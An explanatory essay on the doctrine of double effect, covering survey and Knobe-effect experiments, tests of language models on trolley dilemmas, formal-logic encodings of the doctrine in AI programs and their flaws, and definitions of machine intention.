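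People therefore seem to judge harm used as a means differently from harm as a side effect, but only slightly unless the agent also touches the victim. Greene explains this as a mental alarm against violence, set off by the combination of using someone, acting on them and applying force. If so, most people don't hold the means condition as a separate principle. But some studies found the effect in cases without violence. For example, many people think it is worse to save five rare books from spilled bleach by using someone's rare book to divert it than by diverting the bleach onto that book.

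Another possibility is that contact merely helps people notice that the victim is a means. Similarly, we need to open our eyes to see that something is red, but we don't call it red because our eyes are open. Feltz and May think their data are compatible with this, but point out that defenders of the doctrine have not usually thought the distinction hard to notice.

The pattern appears across cultures. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 website visitors, each of whom judged three cases. On average across the countries, 81% would throw the switch, 72% would turn the trolley onto the looped track, and 51% would push the man off the footbridge. The order was the same in every country. Approval fell by 9 points when the man became a means and by another 21 when the agent had to push him, which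 fits the meta-analysis.

These visitors chose to take part, and about a third were young, college-educated men. Approval also varies widely between studies. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 65% of participants thought it appropriate to throw the switch and 27% to push. The share who approve of pushing has been 12%, 27% and 51% in three studies that recruited different people and asked slightly different questions. The ranking of the cases by approval is much better established than any of the percentages.

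### What approval rates can support

These results matter most to philosophers who defend the doctrine by saying that it explains our intuitions. If those intuitions depend mainly on whether the agent pushes someone, the doctrine explains them less well than its defenders assumed.

Approval rates measure how many people treat two cases differently, not how much more justification each person would demand for an intended harm. A small effect in a survey therefore does not mean that the moral difference is small. Someone who holds the comparative version of the doctrine and counts an intended death three times as heavily as a death that is a side effect will still approve of pushing one man to save five. Everyone in the 51% who would push could accept this version, though they could not consistently believe that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally. To measure how much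 more justification each participant demands, researchers would have to vary the number of people saved until that participant's answer changed.

Surveys can strengthen or weaken one argument for the doctrine, which appeals to common intuition, but that argument also assumes that common intuitions are reliable. A consequentialist can reply that everyone is mistaken, so even unanimous agreement would not prove the doctrine true. Disagreement would not refute defenders such as Moschella, who derive the doctrine from a theory of human goods. On her narrow view of intention, someone who pushes the man off the footbridge does not intend his death, so the case does not test the ban on intentional killing.

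### Knobe's chairman

The American philosopher Joshua Knobe found a different problem with how people decide what counts as intentional. In 2003 he gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In the first, an executive tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The second story is the same, except that the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about helping it.

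The chairman's attitude seems identical in both stories, and the environmental effect is a side effect in each. But 82% of participants said he harmed the environment intentionally, and only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a larger gap, 90.5% against 7.5%. Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, found that the effect occurs in four- and five-year-olds and is not limited to moral norms.

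This could be a serious problem for the doctrine, for the following reason:

1. People applying the doctrine have to decide whether a harm is intended as well as whether there is a proportionate reason for it.
2. People are more willing to call a harm intended if they already think it is unjustified.
3. So their view of whether the harm is justified influences both decisions.

A hospital committee might review the case of a doctor who gave a dying patient a large dose of a sedative. Members who think the dose was too risky may be more likely to say that the doctor intended the death. If they then cite this intention as the reason the act was wrong, their reasoning is circular.

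*Unjustified side effects were strongly intended* (2017) provides more direct evidence for the second step. In three experiments with 660 participants, people judged unjustified harms more intentional than justified ones. Many people may already make intention depend on justification, which Knauer proposed as a reform.

The initial disapproval doesn't have to be consequentialist, since people can object to a harm because it violates someone's rights. But the means condition would no longer be an independent check on the weighing of goods and harms, and Oderberg's reply to Singer depends on that independence. Even the word "foreseen" may not be neutral. Maćkiewicz combined the results of experiments on knowledge and found that people more readily say someone knew about an effect if it violates a norm.

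The best reply is that doing something intentionally is different from intending it. Knobe asked whether the chairman *intentionally* harmed the environment, whereas the doctrine depends on whether he *intended* to. By Duff's test of failure, he did not intend the harm, because the programme would have been just as profitable if the environment had not been harmed. Duff's account also predicts Knobe's result, since it counts side effects as intentional only when they give a person a reason not to act. Harm to the environment is a reason not to start the programme, but a benefit to the environment is not.

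This reply answers Knobe's original experiment, but people may not distinguish the two ideas. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), 100 people rated whether characters in short stories had intended a harm. Ratings were an estimated 0.19 higher when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect, but 0.33 higher when the harm would not have happened otherwise than when it would have. Whether a harm would have happened anyway can affect how bad it is to cause it, but it is little evidence of whether someone was aiming at it. So people asked about "intending" may not answer only that question.

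The chairman is also unusually callous. Some philosophers think participants infer more about his attitude from what he says, and that these inferences explain their answers. Bratman's tactical bomber, by contrast, worries about the children before deciding to go ahead. If callousness explains much of the effect, the effect should cause less trouble in the cases where people usually invoke the doctrine, which involve reluctant doctors and soldiers.

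Feltz and May considered whether Knobe's effect could explain why people distinguish so weakly between the looped-track cases, since people may regard the death as intentional in both. Feltz and May doubt this explanation because approval should then be low in both, but it is often high in both. Several studies also found that people rate deaths caused as a side effect as less intentional than deaths caused as a means.

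Some researchers treat the effect as a mistake. *The Dual Process model*, for instance, describes the judgment that the harmful side effect is intentional as intuitive rather than logical. If that is right, the doctrine could still be true, since people can misapply a sound principle. But they would need to apply it using something like Duff's test rather than their first impression. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* raises the same worry about jurors, who may infer that a defendant killed intentionally because the act was so terrible.

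Another result from the German survey is more favorable to the doctrine. Of the people who read about the harm, 110 said the chairman had not caused it intentionally. They still gave him an average of 3.7 for blame on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.3 from everyone else. Like Foot in her case of the poisonous oil, they blamed someone for a side effect without calling it intentional.

### Testing language models

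In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) put 100 moral scenarios to five language models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model answered every scenario three times with its reasoning mode on, which lets it work through a problem before answering, and three times with that mode off or at its lowest setting. All five approved of throwing the switch. Without the extra reasoning, they disagreed about 21 scenarios, including versions of the footbridge case.

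All five models labelled their verdict on the switch case "utilitarian," but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave as a second reason that throwing the switch uses the worker as a means less directly than the actions in some other versions of the problem do. A utilitarian has no reason to mention this. Turning on reasoning mode changed 1% to 9% of a model's verdicts, but 9% to 19% of its labels. The moral theory a model names is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its verdict.

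Madur warns that the classic cases are almost certainly in the models' training data, so a model may only be repeating a textbook answer. People who accept the distinction also wrote much of what has been published about trolley problems, so agreement from a model trained on their writing is not independent support for their view.

The wording of a question can affect a language model's answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) examines a test whose prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem" and asked for a yes or no. Naming the problem may trigger a learned response, so the study also included a version that only described the situation. Another version put "No" before "Yes," because language models can favour an answer based on its position.

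Many tests of models also repeat the flaw in the original human experiments. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) compared pulling a lever with pushing a man, which changes both the victim's role and the use of force. Several models at first declined to endorse either action, so the researchers had to press them to choose.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confusion with a set of more than 84,000 test items that separately vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses personal force, and whether the agent benefits. Its main finding concerns models that can read both text and images, such as Llama 3.2. When the dilemma was in text, the probability that Llama 3.2 would act was about 0.1 if acting sacrificed ten people to save one, and about 0.6 if it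 sacrificed one to save ten. When the same dilemma was shown as an image, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the numbers. A system whose choices don't depend on how many people are harmed or saved cannot apply the proportionality condition, even if it can tell means from side effects perfectly.

Models can also respond too strongly to how someone describes the benefits. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang's leader to rescue hostages. They then added phrases such as "to prevent greater loss of life," which spelled out the benefit without changing the outcome. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the moral rule, and for most of them these phrases had a larger effect than adding emotional detail or making the victims relatives. The 132 people in a comparison survey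 reacted more to relatives and emotion. If the benefit was already clear, spelling it out should not affect whether it is proportionate.

Knobe's effect also appears in language models. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) asked three small models to rate, from 0 to 10, how intentionally people had caused various side effects. They compared each model before and after finetuning, the further training that makes it follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

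| Model | Gap between harmful and helpful side effects before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma | 0.51 | 3.83 |

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the models learn the bias during finetuning. The researchers could remove it by replacing the activity in one critical layer of the finetuned model with activity from the original. But models without this training are often bad at following instructions, and two of the three gave ratings near the middle of the scale for both kinds of side effect. Those two may have failed to answer the question rather than answered it without bias.

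Fränken and colleagues had already compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect, using matched stories written by GPT-4. The stories involved only mild harms, because severe ones can mask the effects of other factors. The researchers then tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both now obsolete, on ten of the scenarios they had given to people. Both models, like the human participants, judged harm as a means to be less permissible and more intended than harm as a side effect. The distinction had a small effect on people's judgments of permissibility, an estimated 0.09, compared with 0.24 for whether the harm was avoidable.

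One of the stories shows how difficult it is to write a good test. An architect called Noor can renovate a park, but "as a means" to improving its facilities she must close it for a while, which disappoints the residents. The researchers classify this as harm used as a means. But on Duff's test the disappointment is a side effect, because the renovation would still succeed if nobody minded the closure. A model could give the expected answer from the word "means" alone, without working out what Noor's plan requires.

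## Writing the doctrine as a formal rule

Some computer scientists have written the doctrine's conditions in formal logic, so that a program can prove that an act satisfies them or show which one it violates. A language model, by contrast, produces a verdict on a trolley case without any rule that a programmer wrote down. To formalize the conditions, the computer scientists had to define "means" and "proportionate" exactly, and their choices reveal problems that can be missed in the ordinary wording.

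Few people have tried to write the doctrine as a formal rule. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and lists only three frameworks that apply double effect. One of them, from *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), is especially useful here because it treats intention, means and proportion as separate conditions.

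### Four conditions in logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program describes the world using facts that can change over time, such as "this person is dead," and rules about which actions make a fact start or stop being true. A utility function, μ, gives each fact a number at each moment, positive for good effects and negative for bad ones. An act complies with the doctrine if it meets four conditions up to a chosen time H, the horizon.

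| Condition | In words | In simplified symbols |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The act is not forbidden | Γ ⊬ O(not α) |
| F2 | The total utility of its effects exceeds a margin γ | Σ [μ(facts α starts) − μ(facts α ends)] > γ |
| F3 | The agent intends some good effect and no bad effect | Γ ⊢ I(g) for some good g, and Γ ⊬ I(b) for every bad b |
| F4 | No bad effect is a means to a good one | Γ ⊢ not (b ▷ g) for every bad b and good g |

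Here α is the act and Γ is all the information the program has. Γ ⊢ means that the program can prove what follows, and Γ ⊬ that it can't. O stands for "ought," I for "intends" and ▷ for "is a means to." The sum in F2 covers every moment after the act up to H. (The published formulas for F1 and for "means" seem to contain slips, so this account follows the paper's verbal definitions.)

F1 needs a list of forbidden acts, just as the traditional first condition needs a prior view about which acts are wrong in themselves. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also state a fifth condition, taken from Khatchadourian, that if the act has bad effects, the agent would rather not have been in the situation. They left it out of the program because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances.

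F3 depends on information about the agent that somebody has to supply. In the trolley simulations, the programmers tell the program that the agent ought to save the people on the track, and a rule of the logic then converts this recognised obligation into an intention. The second half of F3 is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only that the program cannot prove a bad intention. An agent with bad intentions therefore passes if nobody has recorded them.

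Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that outcomes alone don't determine whether an act complies with the doctrine. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies, although both do the same thing with the same result.

### Deleting the victim

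To find out whether a harm is a means, the program deletes everyone and everything involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the harm was a side effect; otherwise, it was a means.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran two trolley cases through this test. In both, a trolley is heading for two people on the main track. In the first case, the agent can switch it to a side track, where it will kill a third person. If the program deletes the third person, the two still survive, so the death is a side effect. In the second case, the agent can push the third person onto the main track in front of them, where the body will stop the trolley. If the program deletes that person, the two die. The death is therefore a means, and the push fails F4. Both actions pass the other three conditions. The program took less than half a second to check F4 in each case.

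The test gives the standard verdicts and partly avoids the closeness problem. The program deletes the whole man, so it doesn't have to separate his death from his body's presence on the track, which someone could say is all the plan needs. In this respect the test resembles Quinn's account of direct agency.

The resemblance ends when the victim is an obstacle. In Foot's cave, the trapped man blocks the way out. If the program deletes him, the mouth of the cave is open and everyone else escapes, so the program would classify his death as a side effect of using the dynamite. Foot thought any sensible version of the doctrine had to reject this conclusion, and Quinn's version does.

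The same feature affects a later proposal, *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021), which describes a program that locks any gun someone is about to use wrongly. In one of the paper's two simulations, the program lets the police shoot a gunman because the doctrine permits killing him to save four officers. Under the deletion test, his death would be a side effect, since the officers would also be safe if he weren't there. Most people will agree that the police may shoot, but the test gives the same result for the gunman as for the innocent man in the cave.

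Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition becomes unintuitive when the same object is involved in both effects. Their example is hitting a window with a bat. Deleting everything involved in the blow removes the window as well as the bat, so the window can't break.

This flaw matters most in medicine, where the same patient usually receives both the harm and the benefit. Suppose a drug damages a woman's hearing before it cures her infection. When the program deletes the patient, nobody is left to cure, so it classifies the hearing loss as a means to the cure, and the treatment fails F4. Duff's test of failure gives the right answer, because the drug would have worked just as well if her hearing had survived.

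### Deleting only the harm

Other programs come closer to Duff's test by removing the harmful fact but not the person. One is HERA, a software library that lets robots apply several ethical principles to the same case. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) builds on a formal version of the doctrine that Martin Mose Bentzen published in 2016 but did not implement.

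The HERA program represents a situation as true-or-false statements joined by equations. To test whether a bad consequence is a means to a good one, it sets the bad consequence to false, recalculates everything else from the equations, and checks whether the good consequence becomes false too.

In one example, a care robot lies to the elderly Mr Smith, telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises more. He believes it, starts exercising and becomes healthy. When the program removes his false belief from the model, he is no longer motivated to exercise and doesn't become healthy. The deception is therefore a means to his health, so HERA forbids the lie, even though the model values the false belief at −1 and his health at +5.

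HERA handles this case well because the robot's plan depends on the bad effect. In another example, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, which would save the other three. HERA permits this. Lindner and colleagues explain that, on their definition, throwing him overboard does not cause his death, because he would have drowned anyway. This reason is uncomfortable because the victim in McMahan's Altruistic Killer case was also about to die, and killing him still seemed wrong.

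But HERA would permit the act even if the man could otherwise have survived. The boat stays afloat because he is no longer in it, not because he is dead. If the program sets his death to false, the other three are still safe, so his death is a side effect. This is the cavers' plea again, written as equations. (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test gives the same result, since without him the boat would not be overloaded.)

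Programmers can avoid this result by describing the facts less finely. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the approach from single acts to whole plans. Its model of the footbridge case has one fact for "the man is dead on the track." When the program deletes that fact, the trolley hits the five, so the death counts as a means. If a programmer instead used two facts, "the man is on the track" and "the man is dead," and made the trolley stop because of the first, deleting the second would leave the five safe. The death would then count as a side effect.

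The push would still fail in the second programmer's model if pushing were wrong in itself, and Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel give it a value of −1 for that reason. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) hold that pushing, unlike stealing or lying, is not wrong in itself. A programmer who agreed with them and also split the fact in two would have a program that permits the push. The logic would contain no mistake, but the verdict would depend on how the programmer had chosen to describe the man's position and his death.

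### Events and causal paths

Berreby and colleagues wanted the program to do more of the moral reasoning itself. They criticised an earlier program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya that contained separate labels for intentional and unintentional killing. The programmers had to attach the right label to each case, so they had already answered the question that the program was supposed to settle. (Pereira and Saptawijaya later used counterfactuals for the means condition, checking whether the good effect would still have happened without the harm.)

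In the program by Berreby and colleagues, one set of rules describes how the world works and another applies the doctrine to it. An event is undesirable if it violates a right, such as the right to life. An act is impermissible if it causes an undesirable event that in turn produces a desirable event or prevents another undesirable one. Berreby and colleagues use this rule for both the intention condition and the means condition, because they hold that using an event as a means is equivalent to intending it.

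The program follows chains of causes instead of checking what would have happened otherwise. In a standard example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock, but Billy was ready to throw one if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, so her throw is not a cause under HERA's definition. A program that follows the chain from her throw to the broken bottle correctly identifies the throw as a cause. It would also identify the crew's act of throwing the big man into the sea as the cause of his death.

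In the footbridge case, the crash that kills the onlooker also stops the train from reaching the five. The program treats this crash as one undesirable event with two effects, so it classifies the push as impermissible. That avoids the closeness problem, but the program also forbids the tactical bomber's raid if one explosion both destroys the munitions factory and kills the people next door. Like the crash, that explosion is an undesirable event that prevents later deaths. A programmer could permit the raid by dividing the explosion into two events, but could then divide the crash in the same way. Bennett posed the same dilemma for philosophers who rely on the identity of events.

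All of these programs can distinguish a means from a side effect once somebody has decided which facts or events to list. In HERA's models, refraining from action has no direct consequences, so Lindner and colleagues' table of verdicts marks the doctrine as not applicable to inaction. HERA therefore couldn't assess Foot's case of the starving beggar.

### The proportionality line

F2 in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's rule corresponds to the proportionality condition. In their simulations, each death has a utility of −1, everything else has 0, and the margin γ is 0.5. The agent causes one death and prevents two. If the program counts the prevented deaths as facts that the act ends, the result is −1 − (−2) = 1, which is more than 0.5.

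The full formula is more complicated because it adds up utilities at every moment. Suppose people die when the trolley reaches them. In the footbridge case, the man dies at moment 3, and the other two would have died at moments 4 and 5. The running total is −1 at moment 3, −1 at moment 4, 0 at moment 5 and 1 at moment 6. The push therefore fails F2 if the horizon is 5 and passes if it is 6, although the same man dies and the same two people are saved in both cases.

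Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger. It does strengthen F3 and F4, because the program has to check more effects, but it weakens F2 when the benefit lasts, because the benefit counts again at every later moment. They suggest that the horizon could even be infinite, in which case any permanent net benefit, however small, would eventually exceed any margin.

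Counting each death only once removes this problem, but a more basic one remains because no fixed margin works for both small and large numbers. The table compares two margins with a ratio test that requires saving at least five people for each one killed.

| Killed | Saved | Margin of 0.5 | Margin of 4 | Ratio of 5 to 1 |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 1 | 5 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
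| 999 | 1,000 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

If F2 requires the net gain to exceed a margin of half a life, an agent may kill 999 people as a side effect of saving 1,000. Raising the margin to four lives forbids this, but it also forbids turning the trolley onto one person to save five, because the net gain is exactly four. The higher margin still allows the agent to kill 1,000 people as a side effect of saving 1,005.

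Raising the margin does not always make the rule more cautious. The commander's day raid on the factory had a net gain of 500 lives, and the night raid 480. With a margin of 490, the rule would permit the day raid and forbid the night raid, which kills far fewer people.

The other programs use similar calculations with different faults. HERA requires the total utility of an act's direct consequences to be above zero, so it also accepts 999 deaths to save 1,000 people. Berreby and colleagues count the people involved in each event and forbid an act if a bad event involves more people than a good one, so killing 1,000 people to save 1,000 passes. Their rule also compares events in pairs without adding them up. An act that prevented one crash with five victims but caused two crashes with four victims each would pass, because neither crash has more victims than the one prevented.

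Lindner and colleagues score a plan by adding up the utilities of all the facts in the final state, including facts the plan did not affect. Suppose a plan saves one person and kills five as a side effect. Its score is 1 − 5 = −4, so it fails. If the programmer adds ten people to the model who are safe at home, each worth +1 for being alive, the score rises to 6 and the plan passes. The obvious fix is to subtract the score of what would have happened without the plan.

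These programs also need a number for every good and harm they weigh, so using them assumes that Grisez was wrong to argue that basic goods have no common measure. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set aside where the numbers come from. Lindner and colleagues let HERA learn from praise and disapproval. In a deliberately silly example, a robot does not know whether baking a cake or killing three people is good. Its degree of belief that the doctrine permits killing starts at 50% and falls to 20% after it observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death. The method might eventually teach a robot which things people value, but it still assumes that each of them can be given a number.

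### Ratio, necessity and fairness

A ratio handles the cases in the table better than a margin does, but it requires separate totals for good and harm, not just the difference between them, and so a decision about which facts count towards each total. The result under either rule also depends on where one act ends and another begins, so an agent can change it by combining acts. For example, killing one person to save two fails a ratio of 5 to 1. If the killing is part of a plan that also rescues eight other people harmlessly, the plan as a whole saves ten people for the one killed, and passes.

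A necessity test would catch this, because the eight could be rescued without the killing. In one version, an act fails if some available alternative does at least as much good with less harm. The program needs a list of alternatives and a statement of the good each must achieve. As with the commander's day and night raids, the verdict depends on how the programmer describes that good. Necessity also can't be the only condition, because an act can be necessary for a purpose too trivial to justify it.

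HERA already contains something similar, called the Pareto principle. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones, and improves on it in at least one way. The principle forbids dominated options. It would forbid a pilot from killing fifty people in a raid if he could destroy the same target and kill only five of those fifty. But if the less deadly raid killed five different people, neither raid would dominate the other, because those five would have survived the deadlier one. The principle would then permit both raids.

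To run a fairness test like Moschella's, a program would need data on who bears the harm, who benefits, and how the agent is related to them. It could then exchange the victims for the agent's own people and check whether the verdict changed. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's utility function gives every death the same value of −1, so the exchange would never change the total and their program would always pass. The test can reveal a commander's partiality, but it can't give an impartial program a limit on how much harm to accept. That limit would have to come from a separate standard, and setting one raises the question that the proportionality condition was meant to answer.

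### Where Singer's charge applies

Singer's charge is correct about F2 as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote it. F2 depends only on consequences, all measured on one scale and added up. Foot's distinction between injuring people and failing to help them makes no difference to the total, because a death counts the same whoever causes it. Other researchers acknowledge the same about their own encodings. Berreby and colleagues call proportionality a "consequentialist requirement," and Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel call their version a weaker form of utilitarianism.

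The charge is wrong about the rule as a whole, provided that F4 works as intended. The switch and the push involve the same number of deaths and both pass F2, but only the switch complies with the doctrine. The rule also permits throwing the switch without requiring it, whereas the utilitarian principle in HERA forbids refraining. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020) therefore classifies double effect as a hybrid of consequentialism and deontology, which judges acts partly by their intrinsic value or the agent's intentions and means.

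That defence is weaker in practice than in theory. In the boat case, and in the footbridge case when the man's position and his death are recorded as separate facts, the means condition no longer excludes the killing. Unless someone has listed the act as wrong in itself, the verdict depends on the sum alone. So whether the whole rule amounts to a consequentialist calculation can depend on how a programmer describes the facts.

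The logic does not require a sum, however. A programmer could replace F2 with a necessity test and a list of duties, such as a doctor's duty to respect a patient's refusal. The replacement would still take consequences into account, but would not add them up. The programmer would have to supply the duties in advance, which supports the objection by Davis and McIntyre that the verdicts depend mostly on other principles.

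### How hard the rule is to check

The means condition makes the doctrine hard for a computer to check. Lindner and colleagues found that the weighing is one of the easy parts for plans, because the program only has to add up the values of the facts in the final state.

They explain why with a plan that lights a room twice, with a lamp and with a candle, so that someone can see an object. If the program deletes the light from only one of them, the object is still visible. Only deleting both shows that lighting the room was a means. Deleting every occurrence isn't always right either. If a plan presses a switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the light as it was, while deleting one changes it. The program therefore has to consider every combination of deletions, and there are more than a billion for an effect that occurs 30 times.

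Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a plan against the doctrine is co-NP-complete. If a plan uses harm as a means, a single combination of deletions can prove it. But with every known method, the work of finding such a combination, or ruling one out, grows exponentially in the worst cases. Checking whether a plan is the best available, as their utilitarian principle requires, is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder. The program has to compare the plan's result with every state that any other plan could reach.

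*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) shows how quickly the number of plans to compare grows. An agent with 30 possible actions has 465 plans if each may contain one or two actions, and over a billion if each may contain any number.

On this measure, the doctrine is easier to apply than full consequentialism because it doesn't require the best plan. But it is also easier partly because none of these encodings contains a minimisation condition. To check such a condition, a program would have to search for a less harmful plan that reaches the same goal, which in the worst case is as hard as the utilitarian check.

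Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's logic can express more than the planning model can, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs, but it has a more serious limit. They acknowledge that no program can decide in every case whether a statement follows from a set of assumptions in a logic this expressive. Their program handled the two trolley cases quickly because each involved fewer than 40 formulas. The program also treats every effect as certain, so it cannot yet weigh a small chance of death against a large one.

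### Work since 2025

Researchers still write ethical principles in logic, but the recent examples concern principles other than double effect or more general methods. *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) attaches weights to arguments, an alternative to a rule that requires an act to meet every condition. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) encodes Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle.

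*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) is closer to the double-effect programs. It uses causal rules to work out the practical consequences of what an agent says, then evaluates the decision under several ethical principles. Unlike the trolley programs, it handles uncertain knowledge and keeps the agent's beliefs separate from the true state of the world. An encoding of double effect would need the same separation to apply Duff's test properly. A program given only the true facts would misjudge the sender of Duff's begging letter, who wrongly believed it would deceive the reader.

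## What it would mean for a machine to intend a harm

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program can check whether an agent intends a harm only because someone has already specified the agent's intentions. Programmers built some older AI systems around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, so an investigator could find the intentions written in the code, as Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023).

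Most current systems learn from data instead. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the program to increase that reward. The finished program consists largely of numbers, none of which is labeled as an aim.

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of intention for machines. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt to find one "the road to hell" in their well-known textbook on multi-agent systems.

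One option is Duff's definition, under which people intend a result if they act because they want it and believe their action might produce it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) notes that this definition does not require planning. If training rewards a program directly for an outcome, perhaps the program wants that outcome. The paper concedes that "belief" may be too strong a word for a program that has no model of what its actions lead to.

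### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another approach defines intention by what would change an agent's choice. It uses a causal model which, like HERA's models, is a set of variables joined by equations, so we can set one variable to a chosen value and recalculate everything that depends on it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given its own beliefs. If it acts in order to affect some outcome, it should lose its reason to act once that outcome is guaranteed. More exactly, an agent intends to affect a set of outcomes, O, by an act, a, if two conditions hold:

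1. Suppose O will turn out just as it would if the agent did a. Some alternative, a′, is then at least as good for the agent as a. In symbols, EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O as a would leave it), where EU is expected utility.
2. No smaller set of outcomes meets the first condition.

The agent also intends to affect each outcome in the set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the case of Louis to explain why the definition needs sets. Louis bombs a lunch table because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He loses his reason only if both deaths are guaranteed, so he intends both. If he wanted only Rufus dead, guaranteeing that one death would be enough to remove his reason. The second condition would then exclude Sibella's death, which would be a side effect.

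The definition separates the two bombers even if they have the same values. Suppose each pilot values his military aim at 100, the children's deaths at −10 and the trouble of flying at −1. The terror bomber aims at the enemy's surrender, which the deaths will bring about, while the tactical bomber aims to destroy the munitions plant.

| | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flies the raid | 89 | 89 |
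| Stays home | 0 | 0 |
| Stays home, but the children will die anyway | 90 | −10 |
| Stays home, but his military aim is guaranteed | 100 | 100 |

If the children were going to die anyway, the terror bomber would stay home, because staying home would be worth 90 and flying only 89. He therefore intends their deaths. The tactical bomber would still fly, because the plant would otherwise remain standing, so the deaths are a side effect for him. Both pilots regret the deaths equally and differ only in whether the deaths help to produce what they want.

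Duff's test of failure is to imagine the act without the harm and ask whether it would have failed, whereas this test is to imagine that the harm is guaranteed and ask whether the act would still have a point. The two usually agree, including in Kamm's case of a pilot who bombs a munitions plant that the enemy will not rebuild because people are grieving for the children killed in the raid. The pilot would still have a reason to fly if only the deaths were guaranteed, because the plant would be standing, or if only its destruction were guaranteed, because the enemy could rebuild it. He would have no reason to fly if both were guaranteed, so he intends both, although Kamm thinks he need not intend the deaths.

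### Inferring intention from a choice

To apply the definition we need to know what the agent values, but an observer often sees only what it did. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that infers an agent's values from its choice. The model starts with assumptions about what people are likely to want, such as a low probability that they want to kill strangers, and updates them based on the act. To find the intended outcomes, it uses an earlier version of the counterfactual test, which removes outcomes from the model and checks whether the agent's best plan changes.

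In one study, 100 people read trolley stories in which a man called Hank throws the switch. The stories covered 11 arrangements, with one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on each track. Participants said whether Hank's act was permissible and whether he threw the switch in order to kill the people on the side track. They were most likely to say he intended to kill when the switch saved no lives on balance, or when it sent the trolley towards his brother.

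The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' answers. The model's several adjustable parameters make this fit less impressive, though a version with only three did nearly as well. To predict permissibility, the best version weighted the probability that Hank intended harm at 0.8 and the net number of lives saved at 0.2.

These results partly answer the worry, raised by Knobe's experiments, that people call a harm intended because they already disapprove of it. If Hank kills two strangers to save one, his killing more people than he saves is evidence that he wanted someone dead. An observer can infer this without making any moral judgment. This inference doesn't explain Knobe's own result, since the chairman states his motive in both stories.

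Cano Córdoba and colleagues use a different measure, which compares what an agent did with everything it could have done. For a car that hits a pedestrian, they calculate the highest and lowest probability of a collision across all reasonable ways of driving. The "intention quotient" is the position of the car's actual driving between the two. If the highest probability is 0.9, the lowest 0.1 and the car's 0.3, the quotient is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25. A high quotient is evidence of intention, provided that the car could have changed the probability substantially.

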